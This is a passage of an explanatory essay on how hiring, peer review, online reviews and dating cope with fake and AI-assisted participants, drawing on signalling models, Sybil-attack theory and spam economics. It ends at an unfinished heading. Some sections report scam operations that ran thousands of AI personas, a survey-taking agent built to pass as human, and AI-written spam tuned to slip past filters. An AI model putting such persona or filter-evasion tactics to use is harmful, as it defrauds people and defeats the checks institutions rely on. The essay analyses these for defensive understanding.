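# What happens to trust-based institutions when synthetic participants become common

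## What identity signals are and what counts as a synthetic participant

Many institutions admit strangers based on evidence that takes little effort to provide or check. Employers shortlist applicants from letters and CVs. Scientific journals send manuscripts to referees whom the editors have never met, online shops publish ratings from customers they know only as accounts, and dating apps introduce people from a few photographs and some text. These institutions rest on trust in the sense that nobody verifies most of what a newcomer claims, and they work as long as most newcomers are roughly who they say they are. All of them had trouble with fake participants well before generative AI, the software that produces text, images, speech and video on request, but generative AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce.

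### Four signals and what people infer from them

On Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post one-off digital jobs, coders apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job posting, and examined whom employers hired before AI writing tools spread. A one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as a $26 cut in price, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value tailored proposals because applicants who wrote them had usually spent more effort on the application, and those who spent more effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. Other visible characteristics, such as a freelancer's reputation on the platform, were a poor substitute, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in ability by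 Galdin and Silbert's estimate. Proposals also took employers almost no effort to obtain, since the applicants wrote them.

In peer review, the signal is often just an email address. Many journals ask authors to suggest referees, because editors are busy and specialists are hard to find. The journal writes to the address the author gave. In ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, whoever received that message could log in under the referee's name with no further check, according to *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, a 2014 Scientific American report. Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher in South Korea, had by then admitted to exploiting this. He suggested referees whose addresses led back to himself or his colleagues. Some of the names were made up. Others belonged to real scientists, whom an editor could have found by searching, the publisher's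 managing editor told Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn papers. An editor became suspicious because the reviews, otherwise unremarkable, came back within a day. The publisher retracted 28 papers.

A shopper cannot test a diet pill before buying it, but a star rating offers the experience of people who have taken it. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Cure Encapsulations, which sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon. The FTC alleged that the owner had paid a website to fabricate reviews and had told its operator that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars out of 5 to have any sales. Ad Law Access' *FTC Announces Settlement Involving Fake Amazon Reviews* (2019) quotes his email asking for "real positive reviews from real aged accounts". The age of an account was itself a signal, since an account with some history looks less like one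 opened recently to post a fake review.

A dating profile carried some information, though it seems the flimsiest of the four signals. Toma and Hancock (2012) report that daters lie often but slightly, with men adding some height and women taking off some weight and posting less accurate photographs. Catalina Toma, who has checked profiles against a scale and a tape measure, explains in On Wisconsin's *Little Online Lies* that most daters hope to meet, and a large lie would come out at the first meeting. This restrains only people who intend to meet, so a swindler who doesn't can claim whatever he likes.

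### Definitions

An **identity signal** is anything an institution uses to judge who a stranger is or how good they are, such as a letter, a profile, a rating, a phone number or an ID document. An institution can easily get one of these judgements right and the other wrong. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), from the scientific publishers' trade association STM, compares the first to the PIN that shows a bank card is yours and the second to your credit history. Moon's referees misrepresented who they were, since their qualifications were sometimes genuine but belonged to someone else. A padded CV misrepresents how good a real person is. If a journal can have only one of the two, STM prefers a verified person without a record to an impressive record that nobody can tie to a person, because a verified person can be held accountable.

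*Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, Donath's study of Usenet discussion groups in the 1990s, examines why institutions accept such weak evidence. It borrows a distinction from biology. An assessment signal requires the quality it advertises, as a stag must be strong to carry heavy horns. A conventional signal gets its meaning from custom, so anyone can send it, just as a weak person can wear a powerlifter's T-shirt. By Donath's account, the text of a CV is a conventional signal, while a long interview is closer to an assessment signal because the candidate has to know things to talk about them. Employers still read CVs first because reading is quick and a mistake at that stage usually does little harm.

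Publishers make a similar calculation. Most require little more than a working email address, and STM's report gives reasons for not simply demanding passports. Honest researchers would find the check a nuisance, some could not pass it, and some authors would move to whichever journal asked least. Not much had changed by April 2026, when Lloyd (2026) wrote that most editorial platforms still accepted personal email addresses as proof of identity, although a new Gmail identity costs essentially nothing to create. (Lloyd runs a company that sells identity services, but STM's own survey of twelve publishers points the same way: they ranked fake non-institutional addresses as the commonest trick.)

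A **synthetic participant** is an account or applicant that someone presents as a particular real person but that is invented, or is run by software, even if a human operates it part of the time. An **AI-assisted participant** is a real person who takes part under their own identity but lets AI write some or all of their contribution. The difference does not depend on how much of the material is machine-made. A dating-app user in CBS News' *In the cutthroat world of online dating, men use AI* called his AI-enhanced photographs "very subtle", but he would be an AI-assisted participant even if the retouching were heavy, because he is the real person behind the account. Moon's referees were synthetic participants even though no AI was involved. This includes the ones with real scientists' names, because those scientists were not the ones refereeing.

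### Three situations that call for different remedies

In public debate, "bots" and "AI fakes" tend to refer to at least three different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

In the first, a human being poses as someone else, or as many people. Romance scams have mostly worked this way. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates run these scams. Most were low-level workers, and many had been trafficked. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, which the syndicate chose because most men would not ask about the details. Workers pasted messages from scripts. Victims rarely wanted a video call, but when they did, some compounds used deepfake software or a stand-in. A detector for AI-written text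 would be a poor tool against these scams, since a person may have typed every word. The evidence has to come from insiders, victims, police and the movement of money. One useful defence is a liveness check, usually a short video selfie that shows whether a live person matching the account's photos is in front of the camera. Match Group now requires one of every new Tinder user, according to *Congressional probe faults Match Group* (Greig, 2026). The check should catch an operator who uses stolen photographs, but not one who shows his own face and lies about the rest.

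Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor controls many identities in a system that treats each as a separate person. The academic publisher SAGE found 130 suspicious accounts around a single ring of authors and referees. Each account might have looked acceptable alone, so the useful evidence was the pattern across accounts.

The second situation is a real person using AI. Freelancer.com introduced a tool in April 2023 that writes proposals for its users, and Galdin and Silbert could see from click data who used it. After AI writing spread, a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted that the freelancer would complete the job. A selfie check would not help, because the applicants are who they say they are. The employer has lost a way to judge ability, and the sensible remedy is another one, such as an interview or a sample of work. How much damage follows probably depends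 on what other evidence the employer has. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a separate study of freelancers, also found that cover letters had become less informative, but found no effect on overall matching rates or wages. According to the study, the harm could be greater in labour markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives.

The third is an autonomous agent, a program that acts by itself and passes for a person. The sharpest dispute about such agents concerns online surveys, where firms pay strangers to answer questionnaires. For two decades, survey researchers followed the rule that "careful, coherent responding is good data", in the words of *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answers surveys coherently and plausibly,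 and concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response came from a person.

In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that this conflates two achievements. One is completing a survey after a human has handed over the link. The other, which is much harder, is operating unattended inside a survey panel, where the agent must build a credible account history and pass checks on its device and on its behaviour across many surveys. They argue that Westwood showed only the first. Their reassurance about the scale of the problem deserves some caution, because the journal rejected their reply, one of them works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it. Still, the distinction seems right, because a laboratory demonstration of what an agent can do doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys, which requires a field check. One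 such check, which Prolific paid for, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The distinction also matters for remedies, since trick questions inside a single survey are unlikely to stop a capable agent, whereas a panel that follows each account over months has more evidence for detecting one.

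Synthetic participants have already appeared on dating apps outside the laboratory. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's report on abuses of its Claude models, describes a network of fake dating apps. The operators, based in China, built more than 20 apps and filled them with over 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. A selfie check could not have protected those users, because the fraudsters would have run it themselves. Someone outside the app has to act in such cases, as Anthropic did here as the supplier of the AI.

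Real operations do not always fit one category. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and left other work to an automated chatbot. Because of cases like this, the definition of a synthetic participant allows for a human who operates the account part of the time. The victim could not have told which messages came from the staff and which from the chatbot, and the agency was fake either way.

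### Earlier fakes and what AI changes

Three earlier lines of research on cheap, large-scale deception bear on this problem. Researchers studying email spam asked how senders can profit when almost nobody replies, and how well filters work once senders adapt to them. Those studying social-media bots tried to count automated accounts and had long disputes over how to recognise them. Those studying review fraud traced how paid-for ratings affected what shoppers bought and what sellers earned.

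The fakes in those literatures were mostly crude or laborious. Donath noted the claim that a person online can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create", and for a long time, time and energy were real limits. A spammer could send a million identical messages but could not hold a million conversations, and a syndicate that wanted to hold many had to staff a compound. AI loosens these limits. It can produce polished, tailored text in seconds and photographs of nonexistent people for almost nothing, and the FBI agent whom KSL interviewed said that scammers now replicate voices as well. Fake video has also improved, as the deepfake calls from the compounds suggest.

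Sustained conversation is probably the largest change, because people have long treated it as hard to fake. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants text for a week with a human operator and a language model, believing both were human. The participants trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, against 18% of the operator's. The sample was small, and unlike in a real scam, nobody lost any money. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a few days of chatting will expose a machine.

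### Why the kind of evidence matters

Studies are easier to weigh when grouped first by method and then by institution, because a method has the same limits wherever researchers use it. A price list for fake accounts shows what a fake costs but not how many are in use, whether the accounts are on Amazon or Tinder. A court case documents one fraud thoroughly but gives little indication of how common such fraud is. The institutions also differ in what they record. Online marketplaces keep ratings alongside sales, so market data are the strongest evidence on reviews. Freelance platforms log applications, hires and finished jobs, which makes their data the best evidence on AI-assisted applicants. For invented applicants, researchers have mostly prosecutions and employer surveys. In peer review the best material is the publishers' own records, since a publisher that investigates can trace every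 paper an account wrote or reviewed, as SAGE did. Dating is the worst documented of the four because the companies hold the data. Outsiders rely on complaints, court files, interviews with insiders and occasional disclosures, such as the internal Match Group documents behind a congressional report of October 2026. Experiments fill part of that gap by testing whether software can win a stranger's trust, but they can't show how often it does so on a real app.

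## Theory: what should happen when a signal becomes cheap to fake

Long before software could write a cover letter, economists and computer scientists worked out what should happen to a market when signals become easy to fake. Their models are useful for isolating one mechanism at a time and showing which assumptions it needs. But the models are deliberately simple, often with only two kinds of worker or seller, so they are a poor guide to how large any effect will be on a real platform. Their predictions also conflict, and data can help decide between them.

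### When buyers cannot tell good from bad

The oldest of these models is about used cars. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, assumed that owners know the quality of their own cars and buyers know only the average. In his example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, and buyers will pay at most 0.75. At a price of 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, the average drops again, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same thing happens at any price, so nobody trades.

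Akerlof concluded that dishonesty costs more than the money cheated buyers lose, because it also drives out legitimate business. The buyers' loss is a misinformation effect, meaning harm from believing fakes. The lost business is a mistrust effect, meaning harm from doubting genuine participants because fakes exist. In the car example, all the harm comes from mistrust, because nobody buys a car and so nobody overpays for a bad one.

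This collapse depends on good sellers being able to stay away. Dating apps therefore look more exposed than hiring, because a disappointed dater can stop using the app, while most people who need a job have to keep applying. The collapse also depends on the gains from trade being modest. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, the same arithmetic would allow every car to sell. In Akerlof's model the number of bad cars is fixed, but fraudsters arrive when fraud is profitable and should leave when nobody falls for it any more. Their arrival could speed up a decline at first, and their departure could then slow it before the market disappears.

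Akerlof expected institutions such as guarantees, brand names, chains and licences to arise in response. In his example of village credit in India, large city banks lent at 6 to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50%. A middleman who tried to profit from the gap would have attracted the worst borrowers, because only the moneylender knew the villagers personally. That knowledge made lending possible but also let the moneylender charge high rates. Akerlof warned that private solutions to the lemons problem tend to concentrate power.

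### When a signal separates good from bad

Sellers of good cars in Akerlof's model have no way to prove their cars' quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) shows how a costly signal can convey quality, because it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality it stands for. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, the extra pay exceeds the cost of the education for the more productive workers but not for the others. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer's experience keeps confirming the belief that educated workers are more productive.

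A job application works the same way. Suppose a tailored letter raises an applicant's expected pay by 50, and writing it takes time and effort worth 20 to an able worker and 60 to an unable one. The able worker gains 30 by writing the letter and the unable worker would lose 10, so only able workers write one. If software reduces the time and effort to 1 for both, each gains 49, so everyone writes a letter and it no longer helps the employer tell them apart. Economists call it pooling when good and bad participants send the same signal. An employer who notices will stop paying the extra 50.

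Employers may still keep asking for cover letters. Spence showed that a requirement can persist when everyone meets it, because an applicant who skipped it would look worse than the rest. If cover letters are still required in five years, that will be weak evidence that employers learn anything from them.

In this example, the signal fails well before the unable worker's cost reaches 1. Everyone writes a letter once that cost falls below 50, a cut of just over a sixth. Real applicants vary more and real letters are noisier, so the decline should be smoother in practice, but a modest improvement in tools could still remove most of the signal's value.

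An employer could respond by asking for more. If AI halved the cost of education for both groups in Spence's model, the employer could double the requirement and sort workers as well as before. But if AI made the cost of writing the same for everyone, no amount of writing would separate able applicants from unable ones. A tool that drafts a whole application seems closer to this second case. Galdin and Silbert simulate the extreme case for freelancers, in which writing costs nothing.

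Losing a signal is not always a loss overall. In Spence's example, if half the workers are more productive, half are less productive, and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive earn 2 minus more than 0.5 in education costs, so both groups are worse off. Spence noted that this comparison leaves out the value of putting the right people in the right jobs, which in hiring is probably considerable.

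He also separated signals, which people can alter, from indices, which they can't, such as age. Some things that people could alter still work as indices because altering them would cost more than it would gain. His example is home ownership, since few people would buy a house just to impress a lender. A live video call, or weeks of attentive conversation, arguably belonged in this category until AI made them cheap to fake.

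### What it costs to find one genuine participant

An institution that can no longer rely on a signal can check participants one by one. Its screening cost is the time or money it spends to find one genuine or suitable participant. If a share f of the candidates are fake, each check has a 1 − f chance of finding a genuine one, so finding one takes 1/(1 − f) checks on average. If the institution spends c on each check, its average screening cost is c/(1 − f).

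| Share of candidates who are fake | Fakes for every 100 genuine candidates | Cost of finding one genuine candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | c |
| 10% | 11 | 1.1c |
| 50% | 100 | 2c |
| 90% | 900 | 10c |
| 99% | 9,900 | 100c |

When few participants are fake, a rise in their share adds little to the work of finding a genuine one, so an institution could barely notice an increase from 1% to 10%. The work rises steeply as the share nears 100%, because fakes then greatly outnumber genuine participants and each one takes another check, however little effort the sender put into it. At some point the institution will give up. If a genuine candidate is worth 20 checks to an employer, the employer should stop considering strangers once more than 95% of them are fake, and hire through acquaintances instead.

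The formula also assumes that the check never makes a mistake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine candidates. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are fake, 5 fakes get through alongside 855 genuine candidates. If 900 are fake, 45 fakes get through alongside 95 genuine candidates, so nearly a third of those who pass are fake. A detector that is adequate for an institution with few fake candidates can therefore be inadequate for one with many.

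### How much weight to give a signal that people can game

Most institutions neither trust a signal completely nor ignore it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight a decision-maker should give it. In their model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it, and in their gaming ability, which is how readily they inflate it. For a product on a shopping site, the natural action could be the average rating from genuine customers, and a seller with high gaming ability would be one willing to pay for fake reviews. The platform sees only a mixture:

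observed rating = genuine rating + m × β × gaming ability

Here, m is how easy manipulation is, and β is the weight the platform gives the rating when it ranks products. A higher weight increases the reward for gaming the rating, so the rating becomes less informative as the platform relies on it more.

Suppose that m is 1 and that genuine ratings and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. A naive platform would set the weight at 1, because that was right before anyone gamed the ratings. If it then kept updating the weight with new data, it would settle at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik prove that it would do better to commit to about 0.59. At that weight the data would seem to justify 0.74, and the platform has to resist raising it. If manipulation becomes ten times easier, the same equations imply that the platform would settle at 0.2. The rating would then account for only 20%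 of the variation in genuine quality, down from 68%, but the platform should still give it some weight.

Only a platform large enough for sellers to adapt to its rules can benefit from this restraint. Frankel and Kartik point out that if one bank among many underused credit data, it would lose out to its competitors. Large gatekeepers therefore have an advantage even without better technology for catching fakes.

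According to Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), a signal that becomes easier to game also becomes a better guide to who is good at gaming it. An employer looking for people who use AI tools well might learn something from an AI-written cover letter, though probably less than from watching the applicant work. The same paper shows that letting more observers see a signal can make it less informative for those who already relied on it. For example, sellers would have more reason to fake a rating that counted on every marketplace.

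Institutions usually have several signals to choose from. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, finds that the best way to combine them gives some signals less weight than a naive forecaster would, to discourage distortion, and gives others more. An employer's move from letters to interviews or work samples would fit this result, as long as these remain harder to game.

### Disposable identities

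In all of these models, each participant has one identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study what happens when anyone can discard a bad reputation by registering again. In their model, strangers meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheats get nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the history attached to a name. When names are permanent, people cooperate because their next partner would punish them for cheating. If people can change names at will, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so newcomers have to fare worse than people with a good record, or nobody would have a reason to keep a good record.

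Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. On eBay at the time, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send the goods to an established buyer at once. In the model, veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, which loses a share α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield, where α is the share of participants who leave and are replaced in each period. The loss is about 5% when turnover is 10%, and about 11% when turnover is 20%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Newcomers could be treated well if everyone stopped cooperating as soon as anyone cheated, but then one slip or one malicious person would end cooperation for everyone.

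Newcomers bear this burden even though most have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick retell a press report about an online support group for parents of premature babies, in which a supposed 15-year-old deceived about 400 members for months. Afterwards many parents stopped posting, the group began verifying members, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would exclude poorer honest people. Friedman and Resnick preferred an intermediary that issues each person one pseudonym per community, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. This resembles what researchers now call a personhood credential, a digital proof that the holder is a distinct real person, designed not to reveal who they are.

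Their model probably understates the problem with AI, because it assumes a person earns good records slowly and one at a time. Software could keep thousands of accounts in good standing until an operator needs them. If fake accounts can easily meet the dues, institutions will have to raise those dues for all newcomers, including honest ones.

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) examined whether an institution could limit people to one identity without an intermediary. He considered a network of computers with no prior information about one another, and asked how one of them could verify that two others are distinct. One option is to set every newcomer a task that uses some resource, such as computing time. But an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest member can then pass as 50 members. The tests must also run simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker can pass them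 one after another and create any number of identities. The other option is to let existing members vouch for newcomers. If ten endorsements are enough, an attacker who controls ten members can admit an unlimited number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, one participant can always pose as many (a Sybil attack), except under unrealistic assumptions.

Douceur's proofs concern machines, and his argument requires participants to have equal resources. Tests that took human attention came close to meeting that requirement, because everyone has 24 hours a day, but AI removes much of that equality. His result is still less bleak for hiring or dating than for the networks he studied. A dating app, for example, can tolerate some duplicate accounts and act as its own central authority.

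Douceur also observed that many systems depend on an outside authority without acknowledging it, and that they can lose their protection if that authority changes its practices. Journals that trust university email addresses, for example, depend on universities to decide who gets one.

### Fake praise, and warnings about it

Fake reviews come from real sellers with real products, so their effect can depend on which sellers buy them. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) shows that manipulation can help consumers. Suppose two products deserve 4 stars and 3 stars. If the better seller buys enough praise to add 0.5 stars and the worse one adds 0.1, the gap grows from 1 star to 1.4, and shoppers can more easily pick the better product. If the worse seller adds more, the gap shrinks. Dellarocas finds that good sellers manipulate more when additional praise is worth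 more to them, after its cost, than to bad sellers.

This is a form of Spence's condition, and it is unclear how often it holds. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that less scrupulous sellers also cut corners on their products, in which case the worse sellers would buy more praise. A seller who expects no repeat customers also has little to lose if shoppers find out. Even in the favourable case, Dellarocas finds a "rat race" when honest opinions are precise enough. All firms would be better off if nobody could manipulate, but any firm that abstained would look worse than it is. AI makes praise cheaper for both kinds of seller, and the model implies that the lower price matters less than which kind responds more to it.

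Dellarocas leaves open what happens when shoppers differ in how suspicious they are. Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, assumes that naive consumers believe every review, while aware consumers know that some reviews are fake but not which ones. Genuine reviewers report quality truthfully, and fake reviewers want only to make a sale. A fake reviewer who always gave the top rating would convince naive consumers, but aware consumers would learn to ignore that rating. Fake reviewers therefore give ratings ranging from moderate to glowing to blend in with genuine reviewers.

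Warning consumers about fake reviews gives fake reviewers more reason to be credible, so they write more moderate reviews. Suppose half of all reviews are fake and genuine ones spread evenly from 0 to 5 stars. By Knapp's equations, if half of consumers are naive, fake reviews start at about 3.8 stars, and 24% of genuine reviews fall in the suspect range. If almost nobody is naive, fake reviews start at about 2.9 stars, and 41% of genuine reviews become suspect. Consumers who remain naive benefit from the warning because the fakes exaggerate less, while those who were already aware lose because they can trust fewer reviews. Consumers as a whole benefit in the cases Knapp could prove and in the examples he calculated.

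The result depends on how Knapp models dishonesty. He contrasts his model with a 2007 model by Kartik and colleagues, in which every sender exaggerates to some degree. Receivers who know this can correct for it, and warnings hurt those who stay naive. Knapp's model seems closer to online reviews, where many writers are honest. Its main limitation here is that the share of fake reviews is fixed, so it can show how their style changes but not whether their number changes after a warning or when they become cheaper to write.

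Honest reviewers may adapt as well. Knapp finds that a reviewer who wants to help others will understate the quality of an excellent product, because a glowing review looks fake. If honest job applicants reason the same way, some may start avoiding polished prose.

### Five predictions that evidence can test

The models support five different expectations about what happens when fakes become cheap.

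| Prediction | Reasoning behind it | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Akerlof: good participants leave, and the average falls further | Fewer completed jobs, sales or meetings, with the best participants leaving first | Fakes multiply while genuine activity holds steady |
| Shift to harder signals | Spence and Ball: institutions move weight to what remains costly to fake | The old signal stops predicting quality, and interviews, tests or ID checks count for more | The old signal fails and nothing replaces it |
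| Penalty on newcomers | Friedman and Resnick: a fresh identity must be worth less than an established one | Newcomers get worse terms than equally good veterans, and the gap widens as identities get cheaper | The gap stays the same |
| Concentration in large gatekeepers | Douceur, Akerlof and Frankel and Kartik: someone must vouch for identities, and size helps | Activity moves to a few platforms or identity providers | Small venues keep their share without buying in checks |
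| Little change | Fakes are still few, the signal never mattered much, or good sellers do most of the faking | The old signal predicts quality as well as before, and matches and screening costs stay stable | Any of the other four patterns |

Several of these can happen together. For example, an institution that shifts to ID checks may buy them from a large provider, which would add to concentration. The number of applications, accounts or reviews is a particularly bad test for collapse, because a flood of fakes raises it even as genuine participants leave. Better tests are completed transactions and who is still taking part.

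Newcomers could do worse than veterans for two reasons. The institution may distrust all newcomers until they build a track record, because fake accounts are cheap. Or newcomers may no longer be able to show their ability through a letter or proposal, while veterans still have a track record. In the first case, the gap should widen as fake accounts get cheaper and narrow once the institution can reliably tell that each newcomer is one real person. In the second, the gap should open when writing tools spread, and a work sample should help close it, but an identity check should do little.

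A finding of little change needs the most careful interpretation, because the models allow damage to appear suddenly. A letter can keep its value until the effort it takes low-ability applicants to produce one falls below a threshold, and screening costs rise little until fakes are a large share of the total. Stable outcomes are reassuring only if fakes are already both easy to make and common in the institution. If fakes are still rare or hard to make, all five predictions imply stable outcomes.

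## Price and infiltration studies: what a fake participant costs and earns

How far fake participants spread depends on what each one costs and earns. Fraudsters do not publish these figures, so some researchers have infiltrated frauds and recorded what happened, while others have tracked the prices fraudsters pay their suppliers. The most detailed infiltration study is about email spam, a useful place to start because email still works even though spam came to outnumber genuine messages.

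### Following 350 million spam emails

In 2008, Storm was one of the largest botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Some of its machines sent spam, and others relayed orders to them from the criminals' servers. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) ran eight of the relays and changed the web links in the orders that passed through. Anyone who clicked one of those links reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The researchers added no spam, because Storm would have emailed the same people anyway.

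The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy that mainly sold drugs such as Viagra. The researchers followed it for 26 days.

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The copied shop returned an error at checkout, so the 28 "sales" are people who tried to buy, and some of their payments might have failed. Their orders totaled $2,731.88, or a little over $100 a day. The eight relays reached only about 1.5% of Storm's network. From this, Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole campaign earned about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. They called this extrapolation dangerous. With so few sales, a repeat could easily have produced 20 or 36. Even so,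 the estimate is far below the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that IBM's Joshua Corman had reportedly claimed for Storm.

The same study casts doubt on whether spam was profitable for someone who had to pay a spammer to send it. Spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million emails, so this campaign would have cost over $25,000 to send. Whoever hired them would also have kept only about half the revenue, with the rest going to the pharmacy. Sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper for the campaign to be profitable. Since Storm kept advertising the pharmacy, Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were probably selling the drugs themselves and paying for little beyond a few programmers. The researchers found this encouraging, because a business with such thin margins should be vulnerable to new defences.

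### Why a tiny response rate was enough

A mailing breaks even when the income from its few buyers covers the cost of everyone who ignored it:

break-even response rate = cost per message ÷ income per sale

Storm's average sale was about $98, of which a sender would keep about $49. If sending cost $4 per million emails, a sender would break even with one sale in about 12 million emails, which is roughly the rate Storm achieved. Kanich and colleagues quote estimates that a paper mailing cost at least 25 cents a letter, so at the same income per sale it would need at least one buyer in about 200 to break even.

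Low response rates never stopped spam because spammers could send more email at little extra cost. The operators of the Storm botnet probably spent most of their money on programmers' pay, which does not rise with the number of emails. If public warnings had halved the response rate, the operators could have made up the loss by sending twice as many. Kanich and colleagues note that earlier filters had already pushed spammers to send more.

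### What spam costs everyone else

In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), the economists Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so firms and consumers lost about $100 for every $1 of revenue.

The $20 billion includes the time people spend on spam, the genuine messages they miss in junk folders, filtering services and extra servers. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) quotes the paper as saying that email needed more than five times the server capacity it would need without spam. The time cost is less certain. According to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), Rao and Reiley multiplied the number of spam emails that get past filters by a cost for each. Nobody pays for that time, so its value is an assumption, and doubling it would double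 that part of the total.

The revenue estimate relies on infiltration studies. Digitopoly gives the spammers' benefit as around $300 million, and a rough check gives a similar figure. Storm's pharmacy campaign brought in about $7.90 per million emails. Spammers were then sending an estimated 120 billion emails a day, which at that rate would have earned about $340 million a year. But this check treats one campaign as typical, which Kanich and colleagues warned against.

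The ratio of 100 also compares American costs with worldwide revenue, and an earlier draft, Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), gives the same ratio for profit, which must be smaller than revenue. But even if the true cost were only $10 billion and revenue were $400 million, others would lose $25 for every $1 that spam brought in. It therefore seems safe to conclude that a fraud can badly burden an institution while earning very little.

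### How email survived

Filters stopped most of Storm's emails. Kanich and colleagues sent some of the pharmacy spam to their own test accounts, and out of every million emails, about 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter in the researchers' own department, on slightly permissive settings, let through about 1,300. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, so they are a poor basis for ranking the providers. Blacklists of known spamming machines also helped. One widely used list included 81% of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any spamming orders. However, many small mail domains appeared to have no effective protection.

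A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes can observe a spam campaign across many of them at once and spread the cost of its filters over all of them. Reiley and Rao argue that these economies of scale helped concentrate email in a few large providers. The theoretical models predict this concentration when identities are cheap, and in email it happened without any law requiring it.

Email providers added sender authentication to filtering. Email originally let anyone put any address in the "from" line. Three later standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the receiving provider check whether the domain in that address authorised the message. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use them since 2024. A spammer can still register a new domain and authenticate it properly, so passing the check doesn't show that a sender is honest, but it does tie the sender's record to a name that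 others cannot use. Providers can then treat a domain without a record warily, much like the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

Email therefore adapted at a considerable and permanent cost. It also had an advantage over hiring and dating, because most of the mail people want comes from senders they already deal with. Strict filtering of mail from strangers can therefore block little that people want, whereas an employer who advertises a job is asking strangers to write.

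### AI-written spam

Spam is also one of the few frauds in which researchers have measured AI use on a large scale. A team from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. Emails sent before ChatGPT's release were almost certainly written by people, so the team used them to measure each detector's false alarm rate. By April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. The share was only about 14% for business email compromise, in which the sender typically poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. Both figures exclude emails that got past Barracuda's filters, so they could miss the most successful uses of AI.

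Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, and that attackers seemed to be testing different wordings against each other. The study's lead author, Wei Hao, told TechRepublic that attackers were mainly using AI to get past filters and remove typos. Use has probably grown since. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) takes the claim in its title from Kaseya, which sells security software and so benefits if the threat looks serious.

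Email has coped with this so far, and the break-even formula suggests a reason. One spam text goes to millions of recipients, so writing it already cost almost nothing per email. AI saves much more in frauds where each target needs individual attention.

### The price of a fake account

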